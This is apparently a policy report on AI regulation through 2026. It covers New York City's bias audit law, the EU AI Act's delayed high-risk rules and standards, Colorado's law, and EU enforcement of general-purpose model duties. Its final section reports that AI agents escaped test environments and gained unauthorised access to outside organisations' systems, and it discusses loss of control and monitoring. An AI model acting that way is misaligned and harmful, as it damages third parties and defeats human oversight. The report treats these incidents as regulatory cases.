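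In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, better tracking of complaints, checks that audits are renewed each year, and interviews and demonstrations of tools where needed. But it declined to look for violators beyond the complaints it received, to study why there were so few complaints, or to investigate all 17 possible violations, so employers that disclosed nothing remained largely beyond its enforcement.

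The department has since become more active overall. Its commissioner since early 2026, Samuel Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff and a new research division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) said Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees. These steps make enforcement more likely, but none changes the definition that lets employers opt out.

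### Why so few employers published

Low fines are the weakest explanation. Wright and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year, at $1,500 a day. That is more than the $365,000 iTutorGroup paid in 2023 to settle the first federal case over biased hiring software. As in the simple model of complying or waiting, raising the maximum would have done little when almost nobody expected to pay anything.

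Auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. These employers had accepted that the law applied to them, so its vague scope cannot explain their decision, but legal advice can. A published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency build a discrimination case, and no federal rule protects an employer that publishes its results. A lawyer could reasonably conclude that a small city fine was the lesser risk. Some employers still published ratios below 0.8, which appeared in half of the published audits.

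The law's vague scope best explains why the other employers stayed silent. Employers' replies fit this explanation, though an employer that was hiding something would probably have given the same answer. The vague scope also made enforcement harder, because the department would have to find out how much weight a recruiter gave to a score before it could prove a breach.

Even so, the department could have done much more under the existing definition. Wright and colleagues say the law does not let it investigate on its own initiative, but the state's auditors concluded that it may act without a complaint and rarely did. The auditors are probably right, since WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. Doubts about scope also do not explain why the department missed the 17 possible violations, because those involved documents that employers had already published.

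More active enforcement would therefore probably have improved the published audits, but reaching the employers that published nothing also requires a different definition of the tools the law covers. Wright and colleagues would cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. Gerchick and colleagues would make employers register an audit with the city before using a tool, but registration alone would not catch an employer that considers itself exempt. The city could also require such employers to file a short statement of which software they use and why they think the law does not apply, so that investigators have a claim to check.

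## EU rules for high-risk AI were postponed because standards were missing (2024 to 2028)

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies software that ranks job applicants as high-risk. New York City tried to regulate such software with a yearly bias audit, but the Act requires far more of its makers. Before the first sale, they must control risks and the quality of their training data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. The EU left standards bodies to work out what these requirements mean in practice. A few days before the requirements were due to apply, those bodies had published only one of the standards the EU had asked for, and the EU postponed the requirements by sixteen months.

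### The timetable before and after

The Act bans a few practices outright, requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, and leaves most other software alone. High-risk systems carry the heaviest duties, and there are two kinds. Stand-alone systems do sensitive work in areas that the Act lists, such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. Built-in systems are part of products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices and toys. An amending law of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the dates as follows, according to the law firm Cooley and the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026:

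| Duties | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans and staff AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, with new bans from 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling users about chatbots and AI-made content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but generators already on sale had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
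| High-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A bank therefore has until the end of 2027 to make its credit-scoring software comply with the high-risk rules, but it has had to tell customers about its chatbots since August 2026. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks still welcomed the delay.

### How a duty becomes something a company can test

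Article 17 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops and sells it, to run a quality management system. This means having written procedures for, among other things, testing before, during and after development, handling data, reporting serious incidents, and setting out who in the company is responsible for what. The provider decides how often to test, but the article doesn't specify how often is enough or which records would satisfy an inspector.

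For a company that sells hiring software, the rest of the route looks like this:

1. The Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a standard. Their joint committee, JTC 21, writes it with experts from industry, research and civil society. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft.
2. The committee publishes a draft for comment, revises it and issues the final text. For Article 17 this is EN 18286, which the two bodies adopted on 12 July 2026.
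3. The Commission checks the standard against the Act and lists it in the Official Journal. An annex shows which clause of the standard matches which legal requirement.
4. The company sets up its procedures according to the standard, checks them and its technical documents itself, signs a declaration of conformity and registers the system in an EU database. Hiring software needs no outside assessor.
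5. If a national authority later doubts the system, the presumption of conformity means that the authority must show where the company falls short of Article 17.

The presumption of conformity starts only at the third step, when the standard is listed. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) said in July that the standard "changes everything", but the listing took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A company that adopted EN 18286 in August could use it as guidance but got no legal protection from it until the listing took effect.

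EN 18286 also covers only the company's procedures, not whether its software is accurate enough or its training data good enough. Other standards are meant to cover those questions. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas in which the Commission has requested standards, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity.

Missing standards also change how biometric systems, such as facial recognition, are assessed. A provider that fully applies harmonised standards may check its own system. If neither those standards nor Commission specifications in their place are available, it must go to a notified body, the kind of outside certifier that was scarce for medical devices. Late standards would therefore have sent more companies to notified bodies, which were also delayed.

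### Three and a half years for the first standard

The Commission sent its request in May 2023, fourteen months before the Official Journal published the Act, while legislators were still negotiating the text that the standards were supposed to explain. The standards bodies missed the first deadline of April 2025. In June 2025 the Commission updated the request and extended the deadline to August, but the standards bodies missed that deadline too.

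Work sped up after that. At a meeting in late 2025, the Commission pressed for the "long-overdue" standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*. The draft on quality management was then open for public comment, and one on risk management was due soon. In February 2026, the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that the pace had picked up significantly and that the committee had written a guide to how its standards fit together. Yet in October 2026 the European Parliamentary Research Service still counted only one harmonised standard, with the rest in development. EN 18286 was listed 41 months after the request and 18 months after the original deadline.

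The Commission rejected the quicker option of adopting ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023 that describes how an organisation should manage its use and development of AI. It did so because the standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management that the Act requires, and JTC 21 therefore had to write a new text. A company that already holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may be able to reuse much of its paperwork, but the certificate does not give it a presumption of conformity with the Act.

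The Commission could also have written the missing detail itself, because when standards are late the Act allows it to adopt common specifications, which carry the same presumption. It did not do so in time. The recitals of the Digital Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), list the delayed availability of common specifications among the reasons for postponement.

A non-governmental organisation complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that private bodies were writing far-reaching rules without enough transparency or outside participation. On 25 November 2026, after an inquiry of more than a year, the Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission but asked it for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Wider consultation would probably have delayed the standards further.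 But the complaint is serious, because in practice most companies will follow a listed standard to comply with the law, and few people outside the committee see how its members reach their compromises.

### Guidelines and authorities

Companies also lacked guidance on whether their systems were high-risk in the first place. The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on this with practical examples. The Commission missed that deadline, six months before the duties were due to apply (FoxxeLabs, *EU Commission Delays Critical AI Act High-Risk System Guidance for Second Time*, 2026). The delay hurt companies with borderline products most, because a maker of recruitment software knew that it was covered, but the developer of a tool that only reformats CVs might not have known whether it was.

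Member states were late as well. By 2 August 2025 each had to name a market surveillance authority, which checks systems already on sale and can impose fines, and a notifying authority, which approves the outside assessors. The study *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most governments were behind schedule a week before that date. In March 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reported that only eight of the 27 countries were on the Commission's list of national contact points.

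That count may slightly understate progress, since a country can appoint an authority before the Commission updates its list. But a separate tally on artificialintelligenceact.eu was similar on 17 June 2026, less than seven weeks before the original start date. Nine countries had named both authorities, twelve had made partial progress and six had named none. After the Omnibus appeared, Cooley told clients that enforcement bodies were "already operational", which was true of the Commission's AI Office but doubtful for much of the EU.

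A country without a notifying authority cannot approve any assessors. Medical device makers had already found the next steps slow, and the Omnibus tries to shorten them. A certification company can now submit one application for approval under both the AI Act and a product law such as the Medical Device Regulation, if that product law provides for such an application.

### A start date that depended on the standards

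In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission publicly refused, but on 19 November 2025 it proposed a delay.

Under the proposal, the high-risk duties would have started after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available. Stand-alone systems would have had to comply six months after that decision, and no later than 2 December 2027. Built-in systems would have had twelve months, with a latest date of 2 August 2028. For example, if the Commission had confirmed availability on 1 March 2027, makers of hiring software would have had to comply from 1 September 2027. If it had done so after 2 June 2027, their deadline would have been 2 December 2027.

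The Council, which represents the member states, rejected this mechanism in March 2026 and chose fixed dates. Five days later, two committees of the European Parliament did the same by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. Parliament and the Council reached a deal in May. The final law replaced the Commission's "readiness-linked" mechanism with fixed delays (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) and entered into force on 27 July 2026.

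Parliament and Council adopted the Commission's backstop dates as fixed dates, which gave companies the longest delay the proposal allowed but made the date certain. The recitals justify this by legal certainty, which is a good argument because under the Commission's plan a company might have had only six months' notice, while a notified body typically takes more than a year to certify a medical device. That plan would also have exposed the Commission to lobbying over whether a half-finished set of standards counted as adequate support.

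Fixed dates also mean that if the standards are ready early, people who apply for jobs or loans will not benefit from the rules any sooner. At the present pace this is a small loss, because nine of the ten requested areas had no listed standard thirteen months before the new date. The greater risk is that the standards will be late again, and the Omnibus sets no consequence if the Commission fails to have the support ready in time.

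Some of the new deadlines are tight. By 2 September 2027, the Commission must publish guidance on how providers should monitor their systems after sale. That is three months before the duty begins for stand-alone systems, about as long as New York's employers had with their final rules. Makers of built-in systems get more time, with guidelines due a full year ahead.

### Arguments for and against the delay

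Business groups agreed that companies needed more time but disagreed on how to provide it, according to Niestadt's March 2026 briefing for the European Parliament. SMEunited, which represents small firms, wanted the start date tied to the standards and official guidance, because its members cannot afford to write their own specifications. The telecoms associations Connect Europe and GSMA asked for a full year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, preferred fixed dates. Companies of that size can keep up with drafts, so they probably value a known deadline more than a guarantee that every document will be finished in time.

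In the Commission's autumn 2025 consultation, smaller companies mostly asked for tools, guidance and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law. This weakens the claim that business as a whole needed a postponement, although the consultation covered only those who chose to reply.

Civil society groups, trade unions and consumer organisations opposed the delay. The consumer organisation BEUC argued that the changes went far beyond the "targeted modification" the Commission had promised. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, called the package an unprecedented attack on digital rights. The critics' strongest point is that the Commission, the standards bodies and national governments suffered no consequences for preparing late, while people refused a job or a loan by a faulty system must wait longer for protection. Data protection and anti-discrimination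 laws still cover those people, but they don't require developers to test the software before selling it.

In a joint opinion, the EU's data protection authorities supported the aim of fixing the Act's practical problems. They objected to weakening the literacy duty and to a plan that would have let providers skip the public database if they judged that their own system was not high-risk. Parliament and Council kept the registration duty in a simpler form. An EU company that decides it is exempt must therefore at least put its name in the database, and authorities can ask for its reasoning, whereas an employer in New York can decide that it is exempt and tell nobody.

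The Commission did no separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical. It estimated that changing the high-risk timetable would save businesses between 68 and 204 million euros a year in administrative costs. Even the highest estimate is below the 223 million euros it expected from lifting the AI literacy duty. Most of the saving is probably delayed spending, since companies must still comply later.

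Some people think the EU should have used the delay to change the duties themselves. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the demands on high-risk systems excessive and the changes "more cosmetic than real". Civil society groups, by contrast, were urging EU leaders in November 2026 to back full enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). With both sides still campaigning, companies have some reason to doubt that the 2027 date is final.

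### What companies could do while they waited

From late 2025, providers could work from the draft of EN 18286, though the final version might differ. They could also seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, which business customers recognise but which creates no presumption of conformity with the Act. More than a hundred companies had signed the Commission's AI Pact in September 2024, voluntarily pledging to plan how they would comply with the Act, identify their likely high-risk systems and train staff. The pledges did not require them to meet the high-risk requirements early.

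Others could wait, which looked increasingly sensible after November 2025. The law still required compliance by August 2026, but the Commission had proposed a later date, and the Council and Parliament soon backed one. In the simple model of complying or waiting, the chance of a penalty in the first year fell almost to zero, while anyone who complied early still risked having to redo the work.

Some companies that prepared on time lost part of what they had spent, most clearly in machinery. The Omnibus took AI in machines out of most of the Act's direct requirements and required the Commission to write matching ones into the EU's machinery law by August 2028. A manufacturer that had organised its compliance around the AI Act now has to follow a different law whose details have not been written yet. Until machinery standards for AI appear, it can still use the AI Act's standards, which limits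 the loss. The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so some companies had prepared for duties that no longer apply to them.

Less prepared competitors may keep their advantage after the delay ends. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin does not have to meet them unless its design changes significantly, and the Omnibus clarified that one unit sold before that date exempts every later unit of the same type and model. A company could put a hiring tool on the market in November 2027 and keep selling that version for years. The old medical device certificates had expiry dates, but the AI exemption expires only for systems meant for public authorities, on 2 August 2030.

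A major redesign ends the exemption, so in practice it will cover less and less of the software that makers update often. The exemption is worth most for products that change little, and it gives their makers a reason not to redesign them, even when a new design would be safer. The law firm Cooley advised clients to continue their compliance planning. Law firms earn money from such planning, but the advice is sound for a company that expects to keep improving its product.

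### Colorado's shorter delay

Colorado passed a comparable law in May 2024. From 1 February 2026, it was to require developers and users of AI that helps make important decisions about people, in areas such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law, and the attorney general could write detailed rules but did not have to.

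In August 2025 legislators met in a special session and tried to rewrite the duties. They could not agree, so they moved the start date to 30 June 2026, which gave them the next regular session to try again.

Missing standards played a smaller part in Colorado than in the EU. Colorado's law referred companies to existing documents, ISO/IEC 42001 and the risk management framework from the US standards institute NIST, and following one of them could support a company's defence. The EU had judged ISO/IEC 42001 too far from its own requirements. Colorado did not have to wait for new standards, but its legislators had still not settled what they wanted companies to do.

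## EU rules for general-purpose AI models bound firms for a year before enforcement (2025 to 2026)

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI but kept the original start date of 2 August 2025 for its rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Gemini. For the first year, the Commission could not make developers hand over documents, open a model for testing or pay a fine, so they decided for themselves how much to do to comply. One of their duties is to publish a document about each model, which lets outsiders check at least part of what they did.

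### What the Act asks of developers

Every developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that build products on the model. It must also have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes further duties for the most advanced models, which could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping someone attack computer networks or build a biological weapon, or by acting outside human control.

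The Act calls this "systemic risk" and presumes it in any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules. The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) on the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor.

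Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance. For models released on or after 2 August 2025, they must have the required documents ready at release.

Outsiders cannot see most of this work. The main exception is the training summaries. A developer keeps its other documentation private until an authority asks for it, and for the first year the AI Office could request it but not require developers to hand it over. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, as saying that information requests and model access would "become mandatory" only in August 2026. The public therefore largely does not know whether developers assessed their models' risks properly in that year.

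### The detail came weeks before the duties

The Act told the AI Office to have a Code of Practice ready by 2 May 2025, to explain how developers could meet their duties. Independent experts drafted it, with comments from more than a thousand participants, and the Commission published it ten weeks late. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, give the dates of the documents that came out that July. The timeline below adds the steps that followed:

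| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 July 2025 | Commission publishes the Code of Practice |
| 18 July 2025 | Guidelines explain which models and companies the duties cover |
| 24 July 2025 | AI Office publishes the template for the training summary |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for new models |
| 1 June 2026 | Commission appoints its scientific advisers |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission can investigate and fine |
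| 10 August 2026 | Procedure for testing models and imposing fines enters into force |
| 24 August 2026 | AI Office sends its first formal requests |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties begin for older models |

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. Following the Code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies, but no presumption of conformity, because the EU has no harmonised standards for these models.

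Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice. xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Meta still has to obey the Act, but it must show compliance in some other way.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that until the Commission gained its enforcement powers, it would rely on a panel of independent experts to help supervise developers. The panel could send the AI Office formal alerts about dangerous models. But the Commission appointed the 60 panel members only on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so nobody was in place to send an alert for the first ten of the twelve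 months before enforcement.

The fining procedure was also late. The rules on how the Commission gains access to a model, hears a developer's defence and closes a case took effect eight days after its enforcement powers did, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The delay did no harm, since no case could have reached a fine so soon, and it mattered less than the missing advisers.

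### What a training summary contains

A newspaper may want to know whether a developer copied its articles, and a privacy authority whether the training data included personal information. The summary should give such organizations enough information to act on. Developers used to publish more about their data, but they became secretive as competition grew and disclosure increased their legal risks.

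The AI Office's template is a six-page form in three parts. In the first, the developer identifies itself and the model and states what kinds of data it used, such as text or images. In the second, it describes its sources, including public and private datasets, material scraped from websites, its users' data and data generated by other AI models. In the third, it explains how it respected copyright owners' opt-outs and removed illegal content. According to a recital of the Act, the summary should be broad in scope and not technically detailed, so a developer need not name every book.

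In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries on the web, on model pages and on developers' legal pages. They started with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI and found none, more than five months after the duty began. They then found four, from the AI platform Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the company Bria AI, plus a similar document from Microsoft for its model Phi-4. Google and OpenAI had told the news outlet Euractiv that they were still working out what the rules required.

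In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz argued in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that if small teams of researchers could fill in the form, well-funded laboratories could too. They presumed that the large developers were taking advantage of the year without enforcement.

### How the researchers grade a summary

The grade starts from 242 small questions about the document, such as whether it names the developer and whether it gives a contact. A sufficient answer scores 1, a partial one 0.5, and a missing or unusable one 0. The grader multiplies each score by a weight for the question's importance. For example, with invented weights, a developer that names the software it used to copy websites (weight 2) but describes the period of copying only vaguely (weight 1) would earn 2.5 points out of 3, or 83%.

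Each question tests one of six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness count towards the transparency grade. Accessibility and comprehension count towards the usefulness grade, which reflects whether someone can find, understand and act on the document. The researchers average the scores within each section of the form, then across sections, and convert the result into a letter from A+ to F.

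The Swiss model Apertus scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, while Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%. Microsoft's document included a question about whether the company had trained the model on public data. Microsoft responded that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", and it left out the section on user data.

The grades have several weaknesses. The researchers treat optional fields as compulsory to reward developers that volunteer more, so a summary graded C may still satisfy the law. Nobody outside a developer can check whether its answers are true. A developer that trains only on licensed data, as Bria AI says it does, has little to disclose and can easily score well. In the first study, one person graded each summary and another verified the result, a weaker check than two people grading separately.

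The published totals also do not quite match the method. The simple average of the usefulness scores for the sections of Hugging Face's summary is about 70%, but the published figure is 86%. Small differences between grades therefore mean little, though the gap between Apertus and Phi-4 is too large for such problems to explain.

### What the large developers had published by December 2026

The same group's online tracker, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, had found 80 summaries by December 2026 and graded 64 of them. It also listed 46 models that, on a preliminary analysis, needed a summary and had none. This is how seven large developers stood:

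| Developer | Signed the Code | Summaries found | Transparency | Usefulness | Models without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 9 | C, one C+ | D+ | 6 |
| Google | Yes | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| Meta | No | 3 | C | D+ | 0 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20 | C+, one D | C to F | 1 |
| Mistral | Yes | 5 | C | C | 2 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 7 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | 2 | C+ and C | C | 0 |

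The best grades still go to small and open developers. The French company Pleias has an A+ for both qualities on one summary, and the Swiss AI Initiative and the OpenLLM France project also have A grades. But even willing developers miss some summaries. Bria AI does well on two models but has no summary for a third.

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, which all signed the Code, account for 24 of the 46 models without a summary. Meta and xAI, which rejected its transparency chapter, have no models on that list. Google and OpenAI release more kinds of model, so they have more chances to miss a summary, and some summaries may exist where the researchers did not look. Still, whether a company signed the Code is a weak guide to whether it publishes the summaries that the law requires of everyone.

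A D+ for usefulness means that a copyright owner would struggle to do much with the document. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) doubts that such laws, which California also has, can make developers accountable while the practices and reasons behind their choices stay hidden. If that is right, even a perfect summary would leave out the important decisions. But a newspaper that wants to know whether a developer used its articles needs a list of sources more than the reasons for choosing them.

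### Did the approach of enforcement produce the summaries?

The tracker does not record when each summary appeared, so the timing must be inferred from other evidence. In January 2026 the researchers could find no summaries from the six leading developers. On 7 August, five days after enforcement began, Euractiv reported a dispute between the EU and AI laboratories over "half-hearted" disclosures, so some large developers had published something by then. On 26 August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that many developers had still given only sketchy information or none. At least some of the summaries therefore came out between late January and early August, as the date when the Commission could begin issuing fines approached.

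The rise in summaries could instead reflect new releases. The duty applies to each new model, and developers released many in 2026, so the number of summaries would have risen even if nobody feared a fine. Anthropic's record fits this explanation well. It has a summary for every model on the tracker from Claude Opus 4.7 onwards, but none for the six from Opus 4.1 to 4.6, which the Act also covered. A company worried about enforcement would presumably have published those too.

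Other developers did go back and publish summaries for models they had already released. A January search found none from OpenAI, Google or Mistral, but they now have summaries for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large 3, which all came out in late 2025. Microsoft has even published summaries for Phi-1 and Phi-2, two models from 2023 that do not need them until August 2027.

Part of the increase may also come from better searching. The researchers called finding the documents their largest challenge because developers put them in different places, and by December they knew better where to look. Microsoft published a quarter of the 80 summaries, so its decision to document its old models considerably affects the total. Press criticism may also have pushed some companies to publish.

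The approaching power to fine probably got the large developers started, because the duty had produced nothing from them in its first five months. European shops and banks similarly did most of the work required by payment security rules in the last three months before regulators began enforcing them. Bad publicity also came as the fines approached, so the timing cannot separate its effect from that of the threatened fines. Four months after enforcement began, 46 models still had no summary.

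A developer may have reason to keep its summary vague even when it expects a regulator to read it, because copyright owners are suing AI companies and a detailed list of sources could help them. As with New York's bias audits, the regulator may never impose a fine, and a lawsuit could cost far more than the fine would.

### Signing the Code made little visible difference

In June 2026 Bundesdruckerei, the German government's printing company, published a benchmark of 39 language models for use in public offices. In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) scored what developers had published about each model on 21 questions, most based on the Code's documentation form and each worth up to two points. The 18 models from signatories averaged 27.6 points out of 42, and the other 21 averaged 26.3.

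Developers earned two points on one question for having signed the Code. Without that question, the signatories would average 25.6 points, slightly below the others.

Signatories scored higher than non-signatories on explaining how customers may use their models, with 63.0% of the possible points against 46.8%. They scored lower on training data (45.1% against 51.2%) and on computing power and energy (5.6% against 16.7%). The researchers suggest that this reflects which kinds of company signed. Companies that sell access to their models need written terms of use for their customers. Non-signatories include more researchers who release their models for anyone to download, and they have to describe how they built them.

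The comparison has other limits. All the signatories' models in the sample came from four companies, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The sample includes GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, which came out before August 2025, so their developers have until 2027 to bring them into compliance with the Act. The benchmark counts only public information, but the Code asks companies to give much of their documentation to the AI Office or to business customers, so a company could follow the Code and still score badly. The benchmark therefore cannot show that the Code failed, but it gives no sign that signing made companies more open with the public.

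### The argument over a cooperative first year

When the Code came out, the Commission promised that for the first year it would treat signatories who did not immediately meet every commitment as acting in good faith. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision in that period was "very cooperative". Mätzler's firm, Prighter, represents model developers before EU authorities, so Mätzler has dealt with the Office but also has an interest in pleasing clients.

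The Commission had good reasons to start gently. It had published the template nine days before developers needed it and the guidelines on who was covered six days before that, so it could hardly have punished a company for a poor summary in August 2025. Nobody had regulated these models before, and the Office needed developers to explain how they tested them. Signing the Code was also voluntary, and more companies might have refused, as Meta did, if the Office had treated every early shortcoming as a breach. A Commission official told Soares in July 2026 that the Office wanted to keep up a "constructive dialogue" even after it gained enforcement powers.

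Critics thought the Office had been too patient. Researchers and civil society groups wrote to the Commission's leaders before August 2026, urging them to use the powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Touzet wanted the Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, and to look into biological risks and loss of control before an incident forced it to.

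When the letter came, the Commission had just announced that it would fine Google 890 million euros under the Digital Markets Act, its competition law for large online platforms, and President Trump had accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. The Commission therefore also had a political reason for caution, unrelated to how ready developers were.

The late template justified some months of patience but not a whole year, since SpeakLeash, a volunteer-style project with far less money than Google, had filled in the same form by January. The critics' case is weaker for duties that outsiders cannot see, because the Office may have learned things about risk assessments in confidential meetings that companies preparing to defend themselves would not have told it. Reporting also seems to have worked to some extent without the threat of a fine. According to Euractiv, OpenAI notified the EU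 under the Act about a serious security incident in July 2026, before the Commission could fine it for failing to report.

### The AI Office begins to ask questions

On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler notes that these were not so simple, although each was titled "Simple request for information". The Office expected developers to have checked whether they were covered, drafted their documents, appointed a representative in the EU and either signed the Code or met its requirements another way. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions.

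Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevented people, or AI systems, from stealing their models. The Commission also asked how much access they gave to outside evaluators, what they did with safety advice from outsiders and how they monitored a model's use after release. Separately, the Office asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules, including some that had published no training summary or had ignored its earlier informal questions.

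If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to reply. It can also test the model itself or order the company to take particular measures. Individuals and companies can submit complaints and tips through new channels, including a confidential one for whistleblowers who work with developers.

The Office has few people for this work. In July 2026 it had 145 staff in six teams, with 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in the team for regulation and compliance. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, and Touzet estimated that about 35 people worked on enforcement. These figures count slightly different groups. Earlier in 2026, Agence Europe reported that 40 of 140 staff worked on AI safety, so the safety team did not grow in the months before the Office's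 enforcement powers took effect.

The Commission has proposed 38 more enforcement posts, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. If legislators approve them, the new staff will start well after the first cases. The scientific panel and the Office's lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, add expertise but do not handle cases. A few dozen people can send questionnaires to 30 companies, but they would probably struggle to test several developers' newest models at once and also defend a large fine in court, which explains why Touzet wanted them to concentrate on a handful of companies.

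### The summer's incidents

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that AI agents running on its models had left a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. Anthropic then reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September Google said that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, according to Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. The model had apparently treated the companies as part of the exercise.

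These were the kind of event that the Act's systemic risk duties were meant to address, and they happened just as enforcement began. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained in July that Europe had stayed silent about the first incident. The Commission did not yet have the power to demand answers.

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. This is the clearest evidence against relying on cooperation alone. Both companies had signed the Code and had good reason to look helpful after an embarrassing incident, yet the regulator did not get what it wanted until it could compel them to answer.

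The Commission wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected any organisations in the EU. On 9 October it also called a special meeting of the scientific panel on loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The agenda included whether people can still monitor what advanced models do, and the use of AI to improve AI.

### Does the Act cover tests before release?

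Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before it goes on the market. Lawyers told reporters in October that this exemption prevents the Commission from acting on the two incidents, because both happened during testing.

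The Commission can point to another part of the Act, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. If the exemption covered everything that happens before release, the word "development" would have little effect there. The exemption also leaves out tests in real-world conditions, but that phrase describes tests that a company plans to run outside the laboratory and does not fit an agent's accidental escape well. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

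Much depends on whether any of the models was already on sale. If one was, its developer had duties for it whatever else the company was testing, and the exemption for work before release would be hard to invoke. If all were unreleased, the Commission would have to argue that a company with one model on the market must also control the risks of the next one during development. The text allows that reading, but it is strained, and the EU's Court of Justice would probably have to decide.

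The answer matters more for these models than for most products. A laboratory may use a new model internally for months before releasing it, and a model able to break into outside systems can do so during that time. Prototype medical devices, by contrast, rarely hurt strangers. If the lawyers are right, the Act starts to apply only after some of the harm it addresses can already have happened, and the Commission would need the legislature to change the text.

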